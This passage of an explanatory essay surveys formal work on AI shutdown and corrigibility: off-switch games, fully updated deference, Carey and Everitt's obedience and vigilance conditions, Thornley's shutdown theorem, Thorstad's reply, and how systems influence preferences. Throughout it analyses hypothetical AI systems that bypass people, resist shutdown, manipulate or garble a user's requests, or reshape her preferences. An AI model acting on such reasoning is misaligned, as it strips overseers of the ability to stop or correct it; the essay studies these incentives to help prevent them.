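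$$-10 + 0.92^2 \times 10 + 0.18^2 \times 20 \approx -0.9$$

The assistant prefers doing nothing, which is worth 0, to asking. It knows it would go ahead if she approved, and it weighs the risk of a mistaken approval so heavily that it values asking at less than 0.

This failure is harmless because the assistant does nothing, but the same rule can also favour acting without asking. Suppose the plan has a 90% chance of being worth 50 and a 10% chance of being worth −10, and her answers are right 95% of the time. Acting at once then scores 38.6, while asking scores about 36.5. The assistant prefers not to ask because it would obey a refusal.

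Agents that work with ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can also have reason to avoid information. So can an agent that maximises expected utility, if it allows for some chance that it will update its beliefs wrongly. Allowing for this seems sensible, since exact updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical machine can malfunction. However, Neth relies on a result that any such chance makes it rational to refuse information in *some* decision. The result does not show that such decisions are common or that any of them would involve an off switch.

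Designers could avoid the first two problems by building only agents that maximise expected utility. Neth replies that many people are risk-averse and may want their assistants to be too. He also sees a wider dilemma in proving that an AI system will defer. The proof needs strong assumptions, which may not hold for the systems people actually build. Weaker assumptions cover more systems but prove little.

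### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. This assumption is least plausible for the systems people worry about most, which may have more sensors and process information faster than any person. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption but keeps a rational human and a shared payoff.

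In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
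| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its question. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant's best policy is to run legacy code without asking and to ask the human only about modern code. She can then infer from a question that the code is modern, and she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The assistant does better by sometimes bypassing her, even though she is rational and they want the same thing.

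If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision correctly, for an expected payoff of 2, and the assistant could always defer. It would be equally good for her to tell the assistant which system she had and let it decide. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant has no useful information that the human lacks, it can always defer to her, and if she has none that it lacks, it never needs to defer.

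Between these extremes, one might expect the assistant to defer more as the human learns more, but this can fail. In a second version of the game there are three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code:

| User's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

When the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the best policy is always to ask. She refuses on 1.0 and 1.1, which she cannot tell apart, and agrees on 2.0, for an expected payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number and the assistant still always asks, she also agrees on 1.1, and the expected payoff rises to 7/6. But the assistant can now do better by running code A without asking and asking only about code B. She will refuse code B on 1.0 and accept it otherwise, so the code runs in every case except the one where the payoff would be -5,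 and the expected payoff rises to 4/3.

The human's better information makes her more useful for decisions about code B, but only if she knows that the question is about code B, which she can know only if the assistant never asks about code A. Deferring therefore signals which code the question is about, and the best signal may require the assistant to ask less often.

Making the assistant less informed can also make it defer less, and so can letting it communicate with the human through a limited channel. In one construction, a single additional message changes the assistant's best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring. The effects of better and worse information persist even when the human draws no conclusions from being asked, so signalling does not fully explain them.

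All of these policies maximise the human's payoff, but Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff function in a model may leave out part of what she cares about, so the best policy by that function may not be best for her. They show that giving people more information about an AI system's plans does not automatically strengthen its incentive to defer, but they leave open whether such examples occur often in practice.

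### Many decisions, and the cost of asking

The original off-switch game involves a single decision, and consulting the human carries no penalty. Garber and colleagues keep both assumptions, and note that earlier work found that the main results depend on the second.

Suppose an assistant will serve someone for ten days. On the first day it proposes a plan, which she can reject only by switching the assistant off. If she presses the switch, the assistant learns that this plan is bad but learns nothing about its other plan, which is equally likely to be worth 3 or −3 to her per day. If it ignores the switch and asks her about the other plan the next morning, she will accept only if that plan is good, so the expected value over the remaining nine days is 9 × 0.5 × 3 = 13.5, compared with 0 if the assistant shuts down.

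Allowing a third answer, "not that, but stay on", solves this particular problem. If she can reject a plan without switching the assistant off but switches it off anyway, that is evidence that she thinks none of its plans are worth having. This inference is only as reliable as her ability to judge what the assistant might do later, which is much harder than judging a hotel.

A designer could make the overseer's task easier by having the assistant ask her about one small step at a time. She would make fewer mistakes, but the questions would take up more of her attention. A household robot that asked before picking up each cup would interrupt her too often to be useful. Asking about whole plans would interrupt her less but get less reliable answers. Both the demands on her attention and her mistakes weaken the assistant's reason to defer.

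An assistant that doesn't ask before each small act isn't necessarily resisting shutdown. A robot can put cups away unasked and still stop as soon as someone tells it to. The off-switch game, however, treats acting without permission and disabling the switch as the same move. The burden of asking gives the robot a reason not to seek approval, but no reason to ignore a shutdown request that someone makes unprompted.

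### Fully updated deference

The best-known objection to relying on uncertainty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI safety organisation. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* illustrates it with an AI system that considers three utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$, equally likely to be correct. The system believes that people know which is correct, or at least act as if they did. It starts to pursue $U_1$, sees its programmers move towards the off switch, and concludes that either $U_2$ or $U_3$ must be correct, with equal probability.

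The system could now aim for a compromise between the two, or it could shut down and leave matters to people, who will pursue something close to whichever is correct. Write $c$ for the best compromise it can achieve, and $v_2$ and $v_3$ for what people would achieve without it in each case. It prefers to shut down if

$$\tfrac12 U_2(c) + \tfrac12 U_3(c) \;<\; \tfrac12 U_2(v_2) + \tfrac12 U_3(v_3)$$

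If the compromise is worth 40 by either function and people would achieve 60, the system shuts down, even if knowing the correct function would let it achieve 100. So far, the argument for deference also works in this richer setting.

But the system can also avoid being shut down, study people until it knows which function is correct, and then pursue that one. If the delay reduces the payoff by 5, this option is worth 95, and the system resists. It has a reason to protect itself even before it has learned the correct function, as long as it expects to learn it later.

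Trying to block this option by making the system believe that it could never find out which function is correct would undermine its reason to defer. It defers only because it thinks that people's behaviour depends on which function is correct, and if that is so, it can learn from watching them. If it could learn nothing more, it would have no more reason to defer than a system with a fixed goal.

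*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI system whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The system is uncertain which colour that is. When people try to switch it off, it asks them, learns that the answer is red, and carries on. The article also reports an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky on whether the objection succeeds.

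Russell replied that such a system must have started with a prior that gave every other human preference zero probability, which no sensible designer would choose. If the prior excluded the exact truth but included something very close to it, people might still get 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve on their own. He also argued that "keep observing" is an action people might object to, for instance because the system is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless the system is certain that observing is harmless, it has the usual reason to let them decide.

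Yudkowsky answered that a system stops investigating when it expects further evidence not to be worth the time and resources needed to gather it, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule that people can now write down would leave the system, at that point, with an estimate far from what people value. A perfect rule would produce a system that did what people wanted, but that system still would not let them switch it off to correct the rule.

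The disagreement is largely about whether the system could end up with a wrong model that no further evidence would correct. If the system is right that staying on and learning would be best by people's own preferences, then their attempt to switch it off is a mistake, and the case is like that of the toddler in the car. If it is wrong, either it has reasoned badly from its evidence, which more capable systems should do less often, or its prior or learning rule was faulty. On this view, fully updated deference is the same misspecification problem that Carey described, in a system with time to learn.

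That diagnosis seems right, but it gives little comfort. More intelligence would not correct a faulty learning rule, because the system has made no mistake by that rule's standard. Researchers wanted systems that accept shutdown largely so they would not have to get the rule right on the first attempt. If uncertainty makes a system accept shutdown only when the rule is right, it can't protect against a faulty rule. Uncertainty may still be useful for a long time, since a system with much left to learn from people has more reason to listen to them, and researchers could use that time to improve the rule.

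Russell's point about observing holds for a single decision by people who can judge what continued observation would lead to, but people often can't judge this. If a system expects to know their preferences better next year than they can express them today, it will doubt that their request to shut it down reflects the value of keeping it on. Their errors then matter as they did in the hotel example.

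### If her preference never settles

Both sides of this exchange assume that the system is learning about fixed preferences. It might seem that a system could never finish learning about preferences that keep changing, and so would always have a reason to defer.

If a person's preferences keep changing, a robot can remain uncertain about them however long it observes her. Suppose the value of a plan to her changes each day by a random step with a variance of 1, and the robot gets one noisy reading of that value each day, with an error variance of 6. If the value were fixed, the robot's uncertainty would shrink towards zero as readings accumulated. With the daily change, the variance of its estimate settles at 3 before each reading and 2 after it.

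A robot can remain permanently uncertain about a plan's value to a human and still have a reason to overrule her. If its best estimate of that value is 4, with a variance of 3, there is only about a 1% chance that the plan is bad for her. If she is equally likely to err whatever the stakes, deferring is then better than acting only if she errs less than about 0.15% of the time. Even one mistake in 500 decisions is too many.

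Changing preferences also give the robot a permanent reason to stay on, because it can observe the human's preferences tomorrow only if it is running. It never finishes learning, but it can still choose between stopping now and learning more first. Its uncertainty favours deference only while it can learn something from her decisions that it cannot learn as easily in another way.

If she asks the robot on Monday to shut down, her request is good evidence of what she wants on Monday. But if the robot's objective also counts what she will want on Friday, and the robot expects her to change her mind by then, it can believe her request is sincere and still have a reason to stay on.

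## Influencing the request to shut down

In the off-switch game and its variants, the system responds to the person's decision but does not try to distort it. An assistant that talks with its user can also affect whether she asks it to stop, even if her values stay fixed. For example, a user may want a program off if it is reading her email, but not ask it to stop because she doesn't know that it is.

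### A chatbot that always obeys

Carey and Everitt give a small formal model of their chatbot, whose makers trained it to maximise conversation time. The model has five variables:

- $l$ stands for the user's latent values, which the chatbot cannot see directly. It is 1 if the conversation is good for her and 0 if it is bad for her, with equal probability.
- $m$ is 1 if the chatbot manipulates her and 0 if it does not.
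- $h$ is her request, 0 for "stop" and 1 for "carry on". If the chatbot leaves her alone, her request matches her values, so $h = l$. Manipulation flips it, so $h = 1 - l$.
- $s$ is 0 if the chatbot shuts down and 1 if it keeps running. The chatbot chooses this after hearing her request.
- $u = s(2l-1)$ is her utility, which is 0 if the chatbot is off. If it runs, she gets 1 when the conversation is good for her and −1 when it is bad.

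| Chatbot's policy | Conversation is bad for her | Conversation is good for her | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone and obey | She says stop, it stops: 0 | She says carry on, it runs: 1 | 1/2 |
| Manipulate and obey | She says carry on, it runs: −1 | She says stop, it stops: 0 | −1/2 |
| Manipulate and do the opposite | She says carry on, it stops: 0 | She says stop, it runs: 1 | 1/2 |

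The chatbot in the second row does everything she asks, but she would be better off without it. Its logs would contain no ignored instructions.

Manipulation that reverses every user's preference keeps the algebra simple, but it would not help a chatbot whose goal is long conversations, because it would drive away the users who like talking to it. Such a chatbot would do better to manipulate only the users who want to leave. If it succeeded with all of them, it would run all the time and still obey every request. The users' average utility would fall from 1/2 to 0, so they would gain nothing from having the chatbot.

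### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In the general version of the model, the system makes a first decision, the person makes her request $H$, the system makes a second decision, the system shuts down or does not ($S$), and then she gets her utility $U$. The first decision covers anything that might affect her request. Carey and Everitt separate the second decision from the shutdown itself because the decision does not always determine whether the system shuts down. The system may have started other programs that keep running, in which case it has not fully shut down, or she may switch it off whatever it decides.

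Write $U_{S=0}$ for the utility she would get if the system were shut down at that point, and $i$ for the information on which she bases her request. Three conditions then define control over shutdown:

- *Obedience*: $P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$. If she asks for shutdown, the system shuts down. The "do" means that the request is set by hand, regardless of what would have led her to make it, so the condition also covers requests that she never in fact makes.
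- *Vigilance*: if $\mathbb{E}[U \mid i] < \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid i]$, then $H=0$. She asks for shutdown whenever her information implies that shutdown would be better for her. She may also ask when it isn't needed.
- *Caution*: $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$. Shutting the system down does not, on average, leave her below a neutral level of utility.

A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, ensures that the human is vigilant, and is cautious. Such a policy never has negative expected utility for her. Because she is vigilant and the policy is obedient, she requests shutdown whenever it would be better, and the policy complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. So $\mathbb{E}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}]$, and caution makes the right-hand side at least 0.

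The manipulative but obedient chatbot fails on vigilance, since users who would be better off without it do not ask it to stop. The chatbot that manipulates its user and does the opposite of what she asks fails on obedience. Its user still counts as vigilant, because the chatbot stops by itself whenever the conversation is bad for her and she never needs to ask.

Caution rules out a different way of escaping shutdown, in which a system makes itself indispensable without deceiving or disobeying anyone. Suppose a system takes over an electricity grid and dismantles the manual controls. It then runs the grid badly, doing 3 units of harm to the public, but switching it off would cause a blackout that does 10. A well-informed operator would not ask for shutdown, though the system would comply if she did.

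Even shutdown instructability permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt describe a system that cures cancer but also manipulates a person into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would let it run, because she is better off overall. The definition rules out using deception or threats to avoid a shutdown that she needs, but it does not protect her other decisions from manipulation. It also covers only the system's behaviour and its consequences, whereas Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility forbids the *attempt* to manipulate. A condition on behaviour is easier to test because it does not require looking inside the system for its intentions.

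### Stopping when it should and stopping when told

A system could also try to work out for itself when it ought to stop. Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever shutdown would be better for the person given her information:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid i] < \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid i] \;\Rightarrow\; P(S=0 \mid i) = 1$$

The condition for shutdown alignment does not include the user's request. Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but so is the chatbot that manipulates the user and does the opposite of what she requests. This chatbot gives her the same average utility as the honest one, 1/2, although she has no control over it.

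Her lack of control becomes clear if we consider how she might have been different. Suppose she dislikes the chatbot in every case and always says "stop", so firmly that no manipulation could change her request. The chatbot still does the opposite of what she asks and keeps running, so her utility is always −1, whereas the honest chatbot would have stopped.

*Non-obstruction* turns this test into a definition. The definition uses a list of utility functions that the person might have had, each paired with the way she would then make requests. A policy is non-obstructive with respect to that list if $\mathbb{E}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}]$ for every entry, meaning that she would never do better on average by having the system shut down regardless. The definition compares hypothetical people with different values, so it does not require anyone's values to change.

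Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every such change that leaves a vigilant person vigilant. One direction repeats the earlier proof without the caution condition. The other direction holds because, if a policy sometimes disobeys, a person could make exactly the request it ignores and lose so much that she would be better off with the system shut down, however rare the disobedience. The same construction works for a lapse in vigilance. The theorem therefore allows no exceptions to obedience or vigilance, which is a severe standard for any real system.

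The system that runs the electricity grid satisfies non-obstruction because its operator prefers keeping it on to switching it off. The definition requires only this preference, so the system does not have to be cautious.

Another of their theorems also concerns uncertainty. It applies to a cautious, shutdown-aligned system that controls its own shutdown, does not always shut down, and is uncertain enough about the person's values. The system is uncertain enough if, whenever she asks for shutdown or fails to ask when she should, it cannot rule out that shutdown would be better. Such a system must let her make an accurate request and then follow it. The theorem guarantees obedience only to requests she actually makes under the system's policy, not to every request she might make.

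The chatbot that manipulates and does the opposite does not meet the uncertainty condition. It starts out maximally uncertain, with two equally likely values of $l$, but it can infer her values exactly from a request that it has reliably flipped. If the system knows how it distorted her answer, the distorted answer is as informative as an honest one. Good's theorem gives an uncertain system a reason to want information about her preferences, but no reason to want it in the form of an honest request.

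Carey and Everitt therefore propose letting the system pursue any objective, subject to constraints of obedience, vigilance and caution. This works by construction, but vigilance and caution are both defined in terms of the person's true utility. If designers could specify that utility correctly, they would have much less need for an off switch. Since they probably can't, they would have to rely on approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person, or discouraging effects that are large or hard to reverse.

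### An assistant that garbles the request

Carey and Everitt show that an assistance game does not remove the system's motive to manipulate, even though the system and the person share the same payoff. They use two games that differ only in how people respond to manipulation.

Suppose a user is equally likely to want her assistant off, playing music or reading the news. She gets 0 if the assistant is off. Otherwise, she gets 1 if it is doing what she wants and −1 if it isn't. The assistant can ask her plainly, in which case she answers truthfully, or it can ask in a way that garbles her answer. In the first game, garbling changes off to music, music to news, and news to off. In the second, it changes off to news, news to music, and music to off. Garbling also gives her an extra 0.1 whenever the assistant then plays music or reads the news, perhaps because it saves time.

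An assistant that asks the user plainly and obeys her answer gives her a payoff of 2/3, or about 0.67, in both games. If it garbles her answer and knows which game it is in, it can work out what she wanted and give her 1.1 in two cases out of three. That averages about 0.73, so garbling is the better policy for the user.

Now suppose that the assistant expects the first game and is really in the second:

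| She wants | She says | The assistant infers and does | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | News | Music | −0.9 |
| Music | Off | News | −0.9 |
| News | Music | Off | 0 |

The average is −0.6. She would have been better off with no assistant, and much better off with one that asked plainly. If she now asks for "off", this assistant reads her the news, and nobody has told her that only the word "music" makes it stop.

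(Carey and Everitt's payoff formula makes the benefit of garbling 1 instead of 0.1. But a wrong action would then cost her nothing, and the loss of 2/3 that they report for a wrong prior requires a benefit close to zero.)

With a benefit of 0.1, garbling is the best policy only if the assistant is more than 95% sure which game it is in. If it is less sure, the risk of misreading her outweighs the time saved, and it asks plainly. The assistant's uncertainty about how manipulation affects her is what protects her. In both games it knows nothing about what she wants, and this does not stop it from manipulating her. An assistant that has studied how millions of users respond to different phrasings might become sure of how manipulation affects a user while still knowing little about what that user wants.

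### Thornley's first theorem

Most systems are not assistance-game agents, and their goals may be unrelated to the person's payoff. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves a result that covers many of these systems, including agents whose preferences cannot be represented by a utility function.

The agent will be shut down at once if a button is pressed. It has three options. *Leave* means not interfering, *Prevent* makes a press less likely, and *Cause* makes a press more likely. The options affect only the chance that the button is pressed, not what will happen afterwards if it is pressed or if it is not.

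The agent chooses between lotteries, which are probability distributions over possible courses of events. Thornley's first theorem assumes six things about it:

1. *Option set independence.* Its preference between two lotteries does not depend on which others are available.
2. *Backward induction.* It predicts what it would choose or get at the next step after each action, and evaluates its present actions accordingly.
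3. *Indifference to attempted button manipulation.* If two courses of events differ only in whether it tried to interfere with the button, it finds them equally good.
4. *Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries.* Moving probability between parts of a lottery that it finds equally good makes no difference to it.
5. *Transitivity.* If it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
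6. *Better chances.* It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

Such an agent will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers its prospects with the button unpressed, and Cause if it prefers its prospects with the button pressed.

The proof starts from the third and fourth assumptions, which together imply that the agent's choice of option doesn't affect how good it finds being shut down or staying on. By backward induction, each option is then a mixture of the same two prospects in different proportions. Better chances implies that the agent prefers the option with the largest share of the prospect it likes more. For instance, suppose staying on is worth 10 to the agent, being shut down is worth 4, and the chance of a press is 10% under Prevent, 50% under Leave and 90% under Cause. The three options are then worth 9.4, 7 and 4.6.

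An agent that did not care about the button would escape the theorem, but Thornley argues that useful agents usually will care. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts might prefer more facts to fewer in both short and long runs. If each run can yield between 0 and 5 facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. A second theorem implies that an agent that can rank every pair of lotteries will be indifferent between the short run and the long run in at most 6 of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it will prefer one run to the other. Designs that make an agent neutral about how long it runs aim to remove these preferences.

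The theorem applies to influencing the request to shut down as well as to blocking the switch, because "prevent" has a broad meaning here. Thornley's examples include hiding behaviour that people would dislike, making promises or threats, putting up a decoy button, and using misleading arguments to talk people out of pressing the real one.

Thornley doubts that training the agent to dislike interfering with the button would be a reliable way to avoid the third assumption, even though that assumption looks like the easiest to avoid. An agent punished for blocking the button may learn to avoid that particular act but not the many others that have the same effect. Its aversion may also be too weak. An agent patient enough to be useful might give up 50 facts now to avoid a shutdown that would stop it discovering 101 facts later, and it could be willing to do something it mildly dislikes for the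 same reason.

### Thorstad's reply: what a request changes

Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat the things it picks up on walks, but prefers to drop them when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to stay on in general but prefer to shut down when someone asks.

Thorstad adds a step to the model in which a person may request shutdown before the agent chooses what to do about the button. The request can change the agent's choice in two ways.

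A request to shut down can change the agent's beliefs. Suppose that carrying on is worth 10 if all goes well and −1,000 if there is a disaster, that stopping is worth 0, and that the agent thinks the chance of disaster is 0.1%. Carrying on then has an expected value of about 9. Suppose also that people would ask the agent to stop in 90% of the cases that lead to disaster and in 1% of the others. After a request, the chance of disaster rises to about 8%, and the expected value of carrying on falls to about −73, so the agent now prefers to be off. It can satisfy all six of Thornley's assumptions and still comply, since the theorem predicts that an agent with this preference will help bring about the shutdown.

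An agent can also care about the request itself. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will not be indifferent between obeying a request and defying it, even if everything afterwards is the same. Such an agent violates Thornley's third assumption.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* reaches a similar view formally. It derives a version of Thornley's results by assuming that the person's preference about shutdown is independent of her preferences about the task, so that the two add up. It then drops that assumption and lets the value of shutting down depend on what she has said. It gives her instruction lexical priority, so that no amount of success at the task can compensate for disobeying.

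Both halves of Thorstad's reply rest on assumptions of their own. The first assumes that the agent gives weight to the harm the person is warning it about, and regards the person as a good judge of that harm. If the agent cares only about how many facts it discovers, it will infer from a request that someone is about to press the button, which gives it a reason to hurry. The second assumes that the agent cares enough about obeying to give up what it would gain by carrying on.

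Thorstad accepts that these assumptions need defending, but places the burden of proof on those who claim it is hard to design agents that stop before they cause an existential catastrophe. They have to show that agents would care very little about people, even when people warn them emphatically. The dog is not perfectly obedient but will not eat its owner, and an agent can likewise fall well short of always doing what people want and still stop before causing a catastrophe.

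### If the agent can act before the request

In Thorstad's model, the agent acts only after the request to shut down, so it cannot affect whether anyone makes one. But Thorstad's own statement of the shutdown problem requires that agents not try to prevent such requests. The reply therefore also has to hold when the agent can act before the request.

An agent that respects shutdown requests can still have an incentive to prevent them. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the agent, stopping is worth 0, and disobeying a request to stop reduces the value by 20. If someone asks it to stop, it will, because 0 is better than 10 − 20. Before she asks, suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that she will. Its expected value is 5 if it leaves her alone and 10 if it can reassure her so that she never asks. A larger penalty for disobedience would not remove this incentive, since the agent never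 disobeys.

Giving shutdown lexical priority over the task leaves the same gap if the priority applies only to what the person says. An agent satisfies that priority equally well by stopping when told to or by never being told, so it chooses whichever is better for the task, which is never being told.

The half that relies on beliefs does better. In the disaster example, an agent that prevents the request and carries on expects about 8.99. If it leaves people free to ask and stops when they do, it expects about 9.79, because it avoids most of the disasters, though it also stops for a few false alarms. So an agent that weighs the harm as people do has a reason to protect their ability to ask, even before anyone does. If it plans to talk someone out of asking, it must already expect that she might ask, and that expectation is some evidence of danger.

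This example also falls outside Thornley's theorem, which assumes that interfering with the button does not affect the agent's prospects if it stays on. When people press the button because they have noticed a danger, preventing the press keeps the agent on in the dangerous cases too, so its prospects if it stays on are worse. The theorem's button is more like the lightning strike in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' comparison than like an informed person's decision.

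The margin is narrow, however. If people raised false alarms in 10% of the safe cases instead of 1%, leaving them free to ask would be worth about 8.89, and the agent would do better to prevent the request. It would also do better to prevent the request if it gave the disaster a value of −50 instead of −1,000, because preventing the request would then be worth 9.94 and allowing it 9.89. The agent also has no reason to allow the request if it can find out in some other way what people would have said, as the assistant did when it garbled the answer and decoded it.

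Thorstad's reply therefore still holds when an agent can act before the request to shut down, provided the agent shares people's view of the harm and still has something to learn from them. This may well include many agents on the brink of an existential catastrophe, since few goals are worth such a catastrophe. It is much less likely to include the chatbot, because the harm is a wasted evening and the gain is what its makers trained it to seek.

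To close the gap for other agents, designers would have to make the agent care about how shutdown requests arise as well as about obeying them. Thornley's doubts about whether training would make such an aversion to manipulation general and strong enough apply again. Alternatively, the agent could care about the wish behind the request. It would then gain nothing by silencing a person who wants it to stop, because her wish would remain unsatisfied, but it could still gain by changing her wish.

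## Changing preferences and the incentive to change them

An assistant can gain by changing what a person wants only if that person's preferences can change and the assistant's actions can affect them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) uses research in psychology and economics to show that both are true of ordinary people. People often plan to wait for a later reward while both options are distant, then prefer the immediate one as the moment approaches, without anyone having influenced them. After making a choice, they often value the option they picked more than before, especially if their original preference was weak. They also favour a medical treatment more when they are told the chance of survival rather than the equivalent chance of death. An assistant that asks its user to choose may therefore change the preference it is asking about.

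An AI system can have an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. Russell lists this as an open problem in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, and Neth points out that the incentive would remain even if the system always let people switch it off. The standard assistance game keeps the human's preferences, θ, fixed, so studying this incentive requires a model in which the system's actions can affect θ.

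### Rewards that change along with the world

Carroll and colleagues built such a model by extending the Markov decision process. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has these parts:

- a set of states $s$ of the outside world
- a set of states $\theta$ that the person's mind can be in
- the actions $a$ that the AI system can take
- a transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, which gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person
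- a reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ for each $\theta$

The action appears in the transition function, so what the system does today can affect how the person will judge what it does tomorrow.

Carroll and colleagues call θ a "cognitive state" because it covers anything that affects the person's evaluations, including her beliefs and moods. They take her reward function to be whatever the best available learning method would infer if applied to her at that moment. Such methods do not cleanly separate what she values from what she believes or how tired she is.

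Each reward function can score any step, including steps at which the person has a different preference. For example, Alice's reward function in January can score her dinner in June. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total reward when $R_\theta$ scores every step. If a single policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach, designers can choose that policy. Otherwise, the process is *normatively ambiguous*.

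Learning more about the person does not remove this ambiguity. Carroll and colleagues assume that designers know all her possible reward functions and exactly how each action would change them. Her reward functions still conflict over what the system should do, so designers have to decide how to combine them into one objective.

One natural choice is to judge each moment by the preference the person has at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward:

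$$U_{RT} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

It seems reasonable to judge each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. Designers can also end up with this objective, real-time reward, without meaning to. A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over time roughly maximises real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences when she sees the recommendation. Other objectives would count her earlier preferences, her later ones, or those she would have had without the system.

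### Influence compared with inaction

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing each policy with an inaction policy, which always takes an action that amounts to doing nothing. The person's preferences may still change under inaction, and the inaction baseline is the resulting probability distribution over sequences $\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_{H-1}$. A policy *influences* her preferences if it leads to a different distribution:

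$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is optimal under it influences the human's preferences. If even one optimal policy leaves those preferences as they would have been, there is no influence incentive.

This definition does not require the system to intend the influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an objective that rewards a system only for acting randomly. If random behaviour changed people's preferences, the objective would create an influence incentive, even though the system would gain nothing from the change. Earlier definitions counted such changes as accidental side effects, but accidental changes to a person's preferences can be just as large as intended ones.

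An incentive to influence preferences does not have to be harmful. People use tutors and therapy chatbots partly because they want to change. Kanwal and Tran argue that influence on preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable, since any system people use regularly affects what they notice and come to want.

The inaction baseline can also be hard to identify. A news recommender has to show something, so Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as its "do nothing" action and admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary. The baseline determines whether a change counts as influence but does not affect which policy gives the system the highest reward.

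### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example of Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state, or stays in it. He values the two actions as follows:

| Bob's current preference | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
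| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

The user's natural preference implies that the system should never show him conspiracy theories, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, while his influenced preference implies that it should always show them, even if he has stopped being one. No policy is optimal under both preferences, so the process is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system maximises real-time reward. The totals depend on the number of steps:

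| Number of steps | Do nothing throughout | Show conspiracy theories throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Under real-time reward, the best policy over three or more steps is to make Bob a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. His original preference counts against this only at the first step, because his influenced preference determines the reward at every later step. Under the inaction baseline, Bob stays in his natural state throughout, so real-time reward creates an incentive to influence him.

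A defender of real-time reward could reply that −100 understates Bob's objection. If he really doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist, his objection should grow with the number of steps he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues answer that the influenced Bob could then raise his own reward values until influencing him was worthwhile again. Each Bob would have a reason to exaggerate in response to the other, and the process would never settle.

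In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She values a nudge at −100 while tired and at 100 once she has energy. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's, but influencing her seems much more acceptable, and many people would want the trainer to nudge her. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the structure of a DR-MDP may not contain enough information to tell good influence from bad.

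### Why long horizons favour influence

Bob's example depends on particular numbers, but Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about real-time reward. Their theorem applies to a process with finitely many states and actions that meets these conditions:

1. The person has two possible preferences and starts with the first.
2. Every action has a certain outcome.
3. Her preference changes only if the system takes a particular influence action in a state that it can reach.
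4. The change is permanent.

Suppose that, after the change, some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step than any policy could earn without the change, by more than some $\varepsilon > 0$. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough.

The proof compares a policy that influences her with all those that do not:

1. The system goes to the state where influence is possible, takes the influence action, and then follows the high-earning policy. Suppose this preparation takes $k$ steps.
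2. The reward from those $k$ steps is a fixed amount. Spread over more and more steps, it makes less and less difference to the average, so it does not affect the long-run average at all.
3. The influencing policy therefore has a long-run average more than $\varepsilon$ above that of any policy that leaves her preference alone. Over a long enough horizon $h$, its total is higher by more than $\varepsilon h$.
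4. There are only finitely many policies to compare it with, so some horizon is long enough for all of them. Beyond that horizon, no policy that leaves her preference alone is optimal.

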